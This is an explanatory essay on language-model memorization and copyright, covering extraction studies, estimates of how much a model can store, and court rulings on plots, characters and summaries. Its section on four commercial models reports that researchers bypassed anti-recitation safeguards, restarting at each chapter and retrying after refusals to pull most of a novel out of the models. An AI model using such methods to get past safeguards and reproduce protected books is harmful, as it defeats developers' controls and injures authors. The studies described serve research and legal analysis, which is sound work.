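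The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns formulas that move points around in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches or shrinks the space near each point. If the formula uses only polynomials and its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture says that other polynomials can always undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in three dimensions, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes as

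f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because that point could have come from any of the three. A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first coordinate, f₁, is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4.

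Models also helped to extend the result. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Claude Fable 5 with assisting in the proofs. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was given a prompt stating that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and then constructed a counterexample to a related conjecture without further human help.

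These results refute the claim that language models can only reproduce text from their training data, but they don't show how the models found the answers. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. The paper gives a way to find one without AI. We can't tell from the finished formula whether a model combined known methods from many texts, searched through a large number of candidates, or did something closer to what a mathematician would call insight.

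Which of these is right may not matter much for copyright. Mathematicians also combine methods they learned from other people's papers, and section 102(b) leaves those methods free for anyone to use. A model could learn every technique in a textbook without taking anything protected, provided it did not also store the textbook's wording.

### Why reasoning doesn't rule out recitation

Success on new problems doesn't show that a model hasn't stored the wording of its training texts. Suppose an engineer takes a model that passes every test described above and adds a table containing one novel. If a prompt matches a passage from the novel, the program continues with the novel's text; otherwise it runs the original model. The combined program would contain the whole book, but it would score the same as the original model on every test that doesn't quote the novel.

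Real models don't have a separate table, but their training can produce the same combination. Training lowers the model's prediction error on all kinds of text. A general method does this efficiently for a sum that appears with endlessly different numbers, while storing the words works very well for a passage that appears many times in identical form. A large model has room for both, and Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist". The weight edits to OLMo-2 are direct evidence that the two do coexist, since they removed most recitation but left logical reasoning almost intact.

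Failing a changed task also doesn't show that a model is reproducing stored text. A model that adds in base 10 when told to use base 9 is following a habit, which it could have learned from millions of different sums without storing any page that contained them. Wu and colleagues mostly use "reciting" to mean applying procedures tied to familiar conditions, not repeating the words of a particular work.

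Some abstract representations make copying easier. A model that can move a famous tune to a new key has learned the relations between its notes, which is the kind of generality these tests measure. But those relations are the melody, and someone who transposes a protected melody has still copied it. Researchers have to test a model on a particular book to find out whether it has memorized that book.

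## How much training text can be recovered

Researchers have recovered almost all of one famous novel from a language model, but very little text for most of the books and models they have tested. The amount depends on the book, the model and how hard the researchers try, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

### The chance of an exact copy

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. If the model always picks the most likely token, a passage simply passes or fails. With random draws, though, it may recite a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore compute the probability of an exact continuation:

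p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

Here x₅₁ is the 51st token of the passage, and so on. The researchers run the whole passage through the model once and read off the probability it assigns to each correct token, so they don't need to generate any text.

If every correct token had the same probability, the results would be:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of all 50 | Average attempts needed (1/p) |
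|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | less than 1 in a quadrillion | more than a quadrillion |

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 had a 35 percent chance of continuing the text exactly, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the chance is at least 0.1 percent. Even a 0.1 percent chance requires the model to give the right token a probability of about 87 percent fifty times in a row.

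### Why a long match isn't luck

Language models write fluent English, so some exact matches are quite likely even for text they have never seen. Such matches are therefore more likely than they would be for a monkey hitting keys at random, the kind of luck some people use to dismiss extraction. A useful test is to compare how often a model reproduces passages from its training data with how often it reproduces similar passages written later.

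In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ends. When the model had to continue a passage for only 10 tokens, it matched 7.5 percent of the training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.8 percent. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore have been predictable text rather than memorized text. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. The model reproduced only one of the newer passages, and its text turned out to be older than the entry.

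The newer passages also provide a formal test. If there are N of them, a suspected training passage gets the value

p̂ = (1 + number of newer passages with at least as high a score) / (N + 1)

where the score is the probability of an exact continuation. A passage that beats all 5,000 newer ones gets 1/5,001, or 0.02 percent. If it were really new, it would have had only that chance of coming out on top. The comparison also deals with prompts that contain the answer, like the request to repeat lines from *Star Trek*. Asked to repeat a passage, OLMo 2 did so equally often for new text and training text.

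In the earlier study, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. For one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the models had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of exactly continuing any 50-token passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold for extraction is one in a thousand.

A model that recites a passage from a book may have learned it from another source. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a model whose training data included no whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could recite only a few famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

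### Two hundred books and fourteen models

In a study revised in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew 100 titles at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure works and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. In all, they ran more than 3,000 experiments.

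Their main measure is coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation / characters in the book

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 titles. Yet this model had memorized George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Its coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96 percent at the usual threshold, and it remained high when the researchers counted only passages that the model was much more likely to recite:

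| Model and book | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

*Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta.

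When the researchers drew passages at random from Books3, they could extract only about 0.6 percent of them from Llama 3.1 70B. That average doesn't show how much of any one book the model memorized, so a company could accurately report it while distributing a model that has memorized all of *1984*.

Each extracted passage needs its own prompt from the book, so high coverage does not mean that a user could get the book all at once. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* with Llama 3.1 70B from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few letters of its opening sentence. After that, they gave the model only its own output and, because it tended to stop at the end of a chapter, the next chapter heading. They used a procedure that looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored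 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

### What makes a model memorize a book

Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the first extraction studies, describes three patterns in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025). Larger models memorize more, models memorize repeated text more often, and longer prompts make memorized text easier to recover. Models trained on different data did not recite more of the same passages as they got bigger, so the first pattern is not explained by larger models being better at predicting all text.

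The book results mostly fit these patterns. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of the novel, which contain quotations that appear all over the internet. Repetition probably also explains why so many of the heavily memorized books are popular.

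Popularity only partly explains how much of a book a model memorizes. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 percent in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of particular books than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Developers' training choices evidently matter, but nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another.

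Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, tried to measure the effect of single choices. They studied Pythia 6.9B, whose training set, the Pile, combines 22 datasets. The people who assembled it had repeated some of the better texts, such as Wikipedia articles, up to three times. They had also set aside documents at random for testing, which created a natural experiment:

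Yᵢ = α + βDᵢ + εᵢ

Yᵢ measures how well the model has memorized document i, and Dᵢ is 1 if the document was in the training set and 0 if it was held out. Because documents were held out at random, β estimates the effect of training on a document as many times as the developers did. Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 documents from each dataset and found almost no effect on either the model's prediction error or its ability to complete ten tokens exactly.

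This matters for the *New York Times* case, in which the newspaper alleges that its articles received extra weight in training. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra weight does not by itself imply memorization. Their result is compatible with Carlini's, since three repetitions are very few compared with how often a famous passage may appear online. The effect may also be larger than measured, because if other training documents overlap with a held-out one, the model may have learned some of the held-out text anyway, making the two groups look more alike than they should.

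They also estimated the effect of leaving out a whole dataset. Training a new model for each dataset would have cost too much, so they counted how many similar snippets each one had in the rest of the Pile and used that to predict the model's error. For most datasets, the predicted change in error was small, because other datasets contain plenty of similar text. The exceptions were collections of court opinions and medical papers. This evidence is weaker, since it rests on a correlation across 22 datasets, and the counts did not correlate well with verbatim memorization.

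Wei and colleagues propose that courts ask whether a developer practiced "fair learning", which they define as training that "does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". Once an author showed unauthorized copying, the developer would have to show that its training decisions had not contributed substantially to memorization. The proposal would give developers a reason to hold out random samples and publish the comparison. Judges would still have to decide how much memorization is substantial, which may be the hardest part.

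### Four commercial models

Outsiders can't see the probabilities inside a commercial chatbot's model, so *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) judged four commercial models by their output alone. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and the researchers bypassed these in some runs.

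Their score counts only long matches:

recall = words in matching blocks / words in the book

A block has to contain at least 100 matching words, with only small gaps, and blocks have to come in the same order as in the book. For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs gave:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
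| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok began to reproduce the book when the researchers simply asked. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. The first refusal therefore doesn't show that the model had memorized only one chapter. The researchers warn against using the scores to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one.

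Claude also produced at least 94 percent of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most runs on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. Even the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

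The Claude result weakens one reading of Anthropic's claim that its model stores "statistical correlations" and not texts, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights contained enough information to rebuild a novel from its opening. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### How much fits in a model

A model is far smaller than its training data, so it can memorize only a small part of that data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can hold. Memorization is hard to separate from general knowledge of the language when a model is trained on ordinary text, so they trained small models on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn.

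Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. A trained model that gives a sequence the probability P leaves −log₂ P bits of it unexplained. For N sequences, the amount memorized is therefore

memorized bits = 704N − Σ(−log₂ P)

As the researchers trained models on more data, the amount the models memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter on average.

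Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If that capacity were spread evenly over the training data, there would be about one bit for every 520 tokens, which is too little to reconstruct a sentence.

The capacity figure is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 from a similar experiment with different models. A lower figure would make the average even smaller.

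But models don't divide their capacity evenly. The first Harry Potter book has a little over 100,000 tokens. Suppose a model that can already predict ordinary English, but hasn't memorized this book, needs another 3 bits per token to reproduce it exactly. The book would take about 300,000 bits, or one 96,000th of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. If capacity were spread evenly over the training text, the book would get about 200 bits. The average therefore rules out a model containing everything it was trained on, but the model still has enough capacity to store even thousands of famous novels.

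Morris and colleagues also doubt that extraction proves memorization, since a model can produce the answer to a sum it has never seen. They trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With enough training data, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages, so the researchers attribute all the remaining extraction to generalization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates may have remained among the supposedly unseen passages, and that failing to find memorization with one procedure does not show whether another would find it. The experiment also removed repetition, which seems to be what makes models memorize famous books. Its results are a good reason to distrust short matches in text that appears once, but not to doubt the Harry Potter result.

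### What the prompt and the user contribute

Anyone who wanted to extract a book 50 tokens at a time would already need half of it to use as prompts. They might also need a thousand attempts for each passage, and they would have no way to tell which attempt was right. Cooper and colleagues accept that nobody would copy a book this way. The method is still sound as evidence about the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the words the model must supply. The practical objection is also weak when a model generates a copy of *Harry Potter* from half a sentence.

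Researchers can recover much more text when the prompt describes the passage. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, researchers gave three commercial-grade models extra training on some novels, then asked them to write passages of other novels from detailed plot summaries. They generated 100 versions of each passage and counted every run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book. By this measure, they recovered up to 85–90 percent of some books.

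Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measurement is invalid. Five words are far fewer than the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and the summaries supply names, events and some of the wording. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence. The researchers reported that 20 to 51 percent of the book had been memorized in 24 of their 243 tests, even though no single output in those tests matched its passage for more than 20 words. They also didn't test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

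Cooper disputes the headline percentage in that paper but not its longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words. Cooper also thinks it plausible that extra training could reveal a great deal of memorized text. Because Cooper developed a competing measure and took part in most of the large book studies, more work by other groups would be welcome. But other researchers can check the Llama results, since the model weights and the code for testing them are public.

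Another objection is that extraction attacks are not ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately tried to obtain books, and paid about $120 for a copy of *Harry Potter* with mistakes in it, when a novel can be pirated for less. Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors accept that a user who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing output should probably bear some responsibility. But a small chance of reproducing a passage matters more when many people use a model. If a million users gave a model the opening of a passage that it reproduces once in a thousand attempts, about a thousand of them would receive the passage. The output also shows what the weights store, however unusual the prompt.

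Extraction studies also miss some memorized text, so their results are lower bounds. A 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues shows that the gap can be large. They compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer Brown book that could not have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. When they required a passage to be 100,000 times more probable than any in the newer book, the figure was still 55.6 percent.

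Much of this text is practically out of reach. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers estimate that they could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or at least 18.7 percent if they allowed small differences. They therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if someone could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts. An author who wants to show that the weights store a book can cite the 68.5 percent figure, but the smaller figures are a better measure of what users might receive.

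### Carlini's warning to lawyers

Lawyers on both sides cite extraction studies, and Carlini thinks they often draw the wrong conclusions. He studies memorization because a model might leak medical records or credit card numbers, so he looks for personal information rather than expressive writing, uses prompts designed to produce the worst case, and reports a lower bound on how much the model memorized. Most of what he and his colleagues extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears on many websites. This shows that a model can leak its training data, which matters for privacy, but reproducing boilerplate may not infringe anyone's copyright.

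Carlini's first study, from 2020, checked 1,800 candidate texts from GPT-2 by hand and found that about 600, a third of them, were memorized. Some people have cited this as proof that the model memorized only 600 texts out of billions, although the researchers checked only those 1,800. Another study tested 350,000 training images by generating 500 pictures for each, and found 109 near-copies. A defendant compared the 109 with the 175 million generated pictures, but the relevant total was the 350,000 training images tested. Carlini thinks even that rate is of little use for judging copyright, because a study designed around copyright might have found many more copies.

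Carlini advises lawyers to test the particular model in their case. The court in a suit over GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, took a similar view. It found one of his studies unpersuasive, partly because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' code.

The book results support this advice. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a large part of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but very little of most of the other books by authors suing Meta. The amount varied even among Coates's books. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many, are a poor way to bring claims about memorization. Each author's books may need to be tested separately.

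## Plots, characters and paraphrase: between an idea and its wording

Extraction studies count copied words, but a work can infringe without repeating any of the original's sentences. In 1911 the Supreme Court held the producer of an unlicensed silent film of *Ben Hur* liable, although the film took the novel's story rather than its prose. The Southern District of New York (2025) cited that decision in an opinion on the newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. A language model could take a plot or a character in the same way. Protected expression therefore includes more than a work's exact wording, and the boundary between expression and idea varies from one work to the next.

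### Levels of abstraction

The standard account of this boundary comes from *Nichols v. Universal*, a 1930 case that *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) describes as still universally followed. Anne Nichols had written a play in which the children of a Jewish and an Irish family secretly marry, and she sued Universal over a film with a similar premise. Judge Learned Hand wrote that protection can't be limited to the text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But "a great number of patterns of increasing generality will fit equally well" on any work as more of the plot is left out, and at some point these patterns become too general for anyone to own.

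Nichols lost. The two works shared a quarrel between the fathers, their children's marriage, the birth of grandchildren and a reconciliation, and Hand considered this shared plot an idea. He also thought that nobody would ever be able to say exactly where the boundary between an idea and its expression lies.

George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*, which is now the subject of a suit against OpenAI, can illustrate the levels:

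| Level | Example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Honor is dangerous in politics | Free |
| Plot outline | A lord becomes the king's chief minister, learns that the king's heirs are not his children, and dies for it | Probably free |
| Sequence of scenes | Ned Stark's son sees the queen with her twin brother, who pushes him from a tower; Stark goes south, investigates his predecessor's death, works out who fathered the queen's children and warns her; the king dies after a boar hunt, and Stark loses his head | Probably protected, if someone follows it closely enough |
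| Sentences | Martin's own wording | Protected, apart from short or stock phrases |

A writer could still infringe by moving these scenes to a space station and renaming everyone, but probably not by borrowing only the outline. Each further detail borrowed makes infringement a little more likely, and there is no fixed point at which borrowing becomes infringement.

### What courts filter out

A detail can be quite specific and still be free for anyone to use. The Second Circuit addressed this problem in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case about software. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) describes the court's method in three steps. The court first separates the plaintiff's work into levels of abstraction. At each level, it removes whatever is an idea, comes from the public domain, or follows from the need for efficiency or compatibility with other systems.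 Finally, it compares what remains with the defendant's work. Courts have since used similar filters for advertisements, buildings and dolls.

A court deciding what copyright protects in a novel would exclude historical facts, stock characters and the scenes that a genre practically requires, such as a battle in a war story. In *A Game of Thrones*, it would exclude feudal lords, dragons and a disputed throne, but keep Ned Stark's particular history.

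The less of a work is protected, the more closely someone must copy it to infringe. Protection is "thin" for a work made mostly of unprotected material. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court used the word for compilations of facts, in which an author can own at most the selection and arrangement. In the Ninth Circuit, a copy of a work with thin protection usually has to be virtually identical to infringe. A novel has broad, or "thick", protection, so a looser resemblance may be enough. The same similarity score could therefore suggest infringement of a short story but not of a table of statistics.

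Copyright can protect a character separately from the work it appears in. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile had infringed copyright, because Batman's car was a protected character. Under the court's test, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be sufficiently delineated to be recognizable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The Batmobile passed this test even though its design had changed many times.

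Hand wrote in *Nichols* that if *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a playwright might infringe by imitating Malvolio closely, but not merely by writing about a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress. Copying only a character's name would not normally infringe either.

### Counting borrowed events and names

Chen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of copying automatically. They chose 118 copyrighted works of fiction with CliffsNotes study guides and had GPT-4 list about twenty main events from each summary. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which of the other events appeared in the story. The researchers counted a story as copying events if it contained more than five from the list, and as copying characters if it contained more than three of the book's characters,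 matched by name and excluding names already in the prompt.

For literal copying, they gave the model 200 words from one of 16 books and compared its continuation with the next 50 words. A continuation counted if its score for words in the same order was above 0.8, which for two 50-word passages means more than 40 matching words. Some of the results were:

| Model | Near-verbatim text | Events | Characters |
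|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The columns can't be compared with one another because the prompts and thresholds differ. But the two kinds of copying can move in opposite directions. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters.

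Blocking verbatim text had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. The researchers tried MemFree decoding, which rejects any token that would complete a sequence found in the protected text. It cut literal copying by Llama 3 70B from 10.5 to 0.6 percent, while event copying went from 6.9 to 7.2 percent and character copying from 15.6 to 15.5 percent. Telling the model not to copy existing works had little effect on all three kinds of copying.

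Training a model to follow instructions sometimes worked better. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B copied events in only 1.2 percent of stories and characters in 4.2 percent. However, similar training of Mixtral 8x7B reduced literal copying from 1.0 to 0.1 percent but increased event copying from 1.3 to 2.0 percent. A developer who checks only for matching words could miss such an increase.

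These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the design's problems would also affect a study of newer models. When people checked a sample of the stories, they rejected about a third of the events that the second model had found. The researchers also didn't filter out stock events before counting, and an event described in ten words may be generic. Repeating the test with novels published after a model's training would help to show how many matches arise by chance.

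The character measure counts names, which copyright doesn't normally protect, and would miss a boy wizard who has Harry Potter's entire history under another name. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should draw legal conclusions from their experiments.

They also tested how well the models answered questions about the books, and treated this as a useful ability. The smaller Llama 3 model scored 18.6 out of 100, and the larger one, which copied more, scored 40.0. But a "fact" about a novel is something its author made up. Flynn and Tagavi's *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law* discusses *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), in which the Second Circuit held that a book of trivia questions about the television series *Seinfeld* infringed copyright. A model that can answer hundreds of questions about a novel has learned a good deal of the author's expression,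 even though answering any one of them is surely harmless.

### Summaries of novels and summaries of news

In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York considered whether a chatbot's summaries could infringe copyright, and reached opposite results for news and fiction. He was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he decided only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case.

The first ruling, in April, concerned summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting. Diab (2026) recounts in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* that Stein read about a dozen pages of output from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and dismissed this part of the suit. The summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and often presented the facts as bullet points. But Diab adds that two of the summaries contained long verbatim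 extracts.

The October ruling concerned books. The authors had submitted several ChatGPT outputs, and Stein discussed two in detail, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to Martin's *A Clash of Kings*. ChatGPT wrote the outline, called "A Dance with Shadows", in response to a prompt from Martin's lawyers, according to Gizmodo's *George R.R. Martin Can Sue OpenAI Over Game of Thrones Rip-Offs*. TechStory reports that it includes ancient magic involving dragons, a rogue sect of the Children of the Forest, and a new claimant to the throne named Lady Elara, who says she is distantly related to Martin's Targaryen family.

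Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) explains that this is the ordinary test of substantial similarity, except that the jury compares only the protected elements. He concluded that a reasonable jury could find both outputs substantially similar to Martin's work in setting, plot and characters. In a footnote, he distinguished the news summaries from these outputs because the summaries had repeated only unprotected elements such as facts.

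The decision is narrow. Most of the other outputs were much less detailed, according to a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025), and Stein did not rule on them. He also expressed no view on fair use, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The case has since reached the summary judgment stage, and OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in September.

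The law professor Matthew Sag thinks the October ruling was badly wrong. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, he calls it an assault on the idea–expression distinction and warns that it would also make Wikipedia's plot summaries suspect. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes his comparison with an earlier case, where the infringing work was a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* had fewer than 580 words, while the novel has nearly 300,000.

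Sag's objection seems strong for the summary, which is too short to include much more than the second level of the table above and part of the third. Stein also wrote that the summary conveyed the feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", although a discerning observer should usually ignore themes. But a plot invented by one author is the sort of thing copyright protects, and Stein decided only that a jury could find the summary too similar, so a jury might well find that it isn't.

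The sequel outline differs because its events are new, but it uses Martin's setting and characters, and the right to prepare derivative works includes sequels. The claim therefore depends on how far copyright protects an invented world apart from the story the author told in it.

In a third ruling, in November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss news publishers' claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere substituted for their articles. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) reports that the publishers had supplied 75 examples. Fifty were verbatim copies of articles, and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. Diab notes that one output copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with tiny changes. McMahon could therefore allow the claim without deciding whether a summary in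 new words infringes, so her ruling gives little guidance on paraphrase.

Stein's two rulings are easier to reconcile than his critics suggest, at least in principle. A murder in a news report is a fact, while a murder in a novel is the author's invention. Filtering removes the fact but may leave the invention. But a language model could summarize a report of a murder trial and a novel about one by much the same method, so the method would not show which summary was at risk of infringing.

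### Two meanings of "concept"

A common defense of language models is that they store concepts, copyright doesn't protect concepts, and so the models store nothing that copyright protects. This follows only if "concept" means the same thing in both premises, but machine-learning researchers use the word much more broadly than the statute does.

A protected character can easily be a concept in the researchers' sense. The court in *Towle* required a character to be recognizable wherever it appears, and researchers check for much the same consistency when they test whether a direction responds to one thing in many different sentences. If a model represented Batman this way, it would have generalized from thousands of texts, but DC Comics would still own the character.

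Conversely, a model can memorize exact wording that nobody owns. The two distinctions therefore cut across each other:

| | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| General representation | Batman; a novel's detailed plot | Royalty; the French language; how to add |
| Memorized wording | A page of *1984* | The fifty states in alphabetical order; a verse of the King James Bible |

Finding a direction for Batman in a model would not show whether its weights infringe. A direction is only a few thousand numbers and can't contain Batman's story, so a defender of the argument could fairly say that the direction alone is more like his name, which copyright doesn't protect. But the direction is useful to the model only because other weights connect it to the cape, the cave and the murdered parents. If the model stores anything protected about Batman, it is this whole set of connections.

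Flynn and Tagavi, who write for a law firm, go further and argue that models compress every level of a work at once, from plot structure and recurring themes to word choice, so the legal distinction between ideas and expression doesn't describe what a model learns. This is plausible, since training adjusts the weights toward whatever improves prediction, and knowing the plot of a famous novel helps to predict its next page. But they give no measurements. They also write that a model keeps no retrievable copy of any training document, which is hard to reconcile with the copy of *Harry Potter* that researchers obtained from Llama 3.1 70B.

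Some courts have added to the confusion over the word "concept" by comparing the "total concept and feel" of two works to decide whether one has copied the other's expression. Scheffler and colleagues cite critics who think this test makes it too easy to count unprotected elements as similarities.

The argument does work for a model that has learned only very general things, because no one owns a method for finding the slope of a line or the use of a wizard school as a setting. But a developer using this defense would have to show how general the model's concepts are, which is the question Hand asked about plays.

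### Attempts to define the line mathematically

Scheffler and colleagues propose to measure substantial similarity by how much easier it is to produce the second work with the first one at hand. Suppose a plaintiff owns work x and claims that work y copies it. The plaintiff submits a computer program that produces y using x, and the defendant submits one that produces y without the protected parts of x. Each program has a cost:

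cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

The similarity is then the defendant's cost minus the plaintiff's. The second term in the cost, which grows by one bit each time the running time doubles, penalizes a short program that tries every possible text until it finds y.

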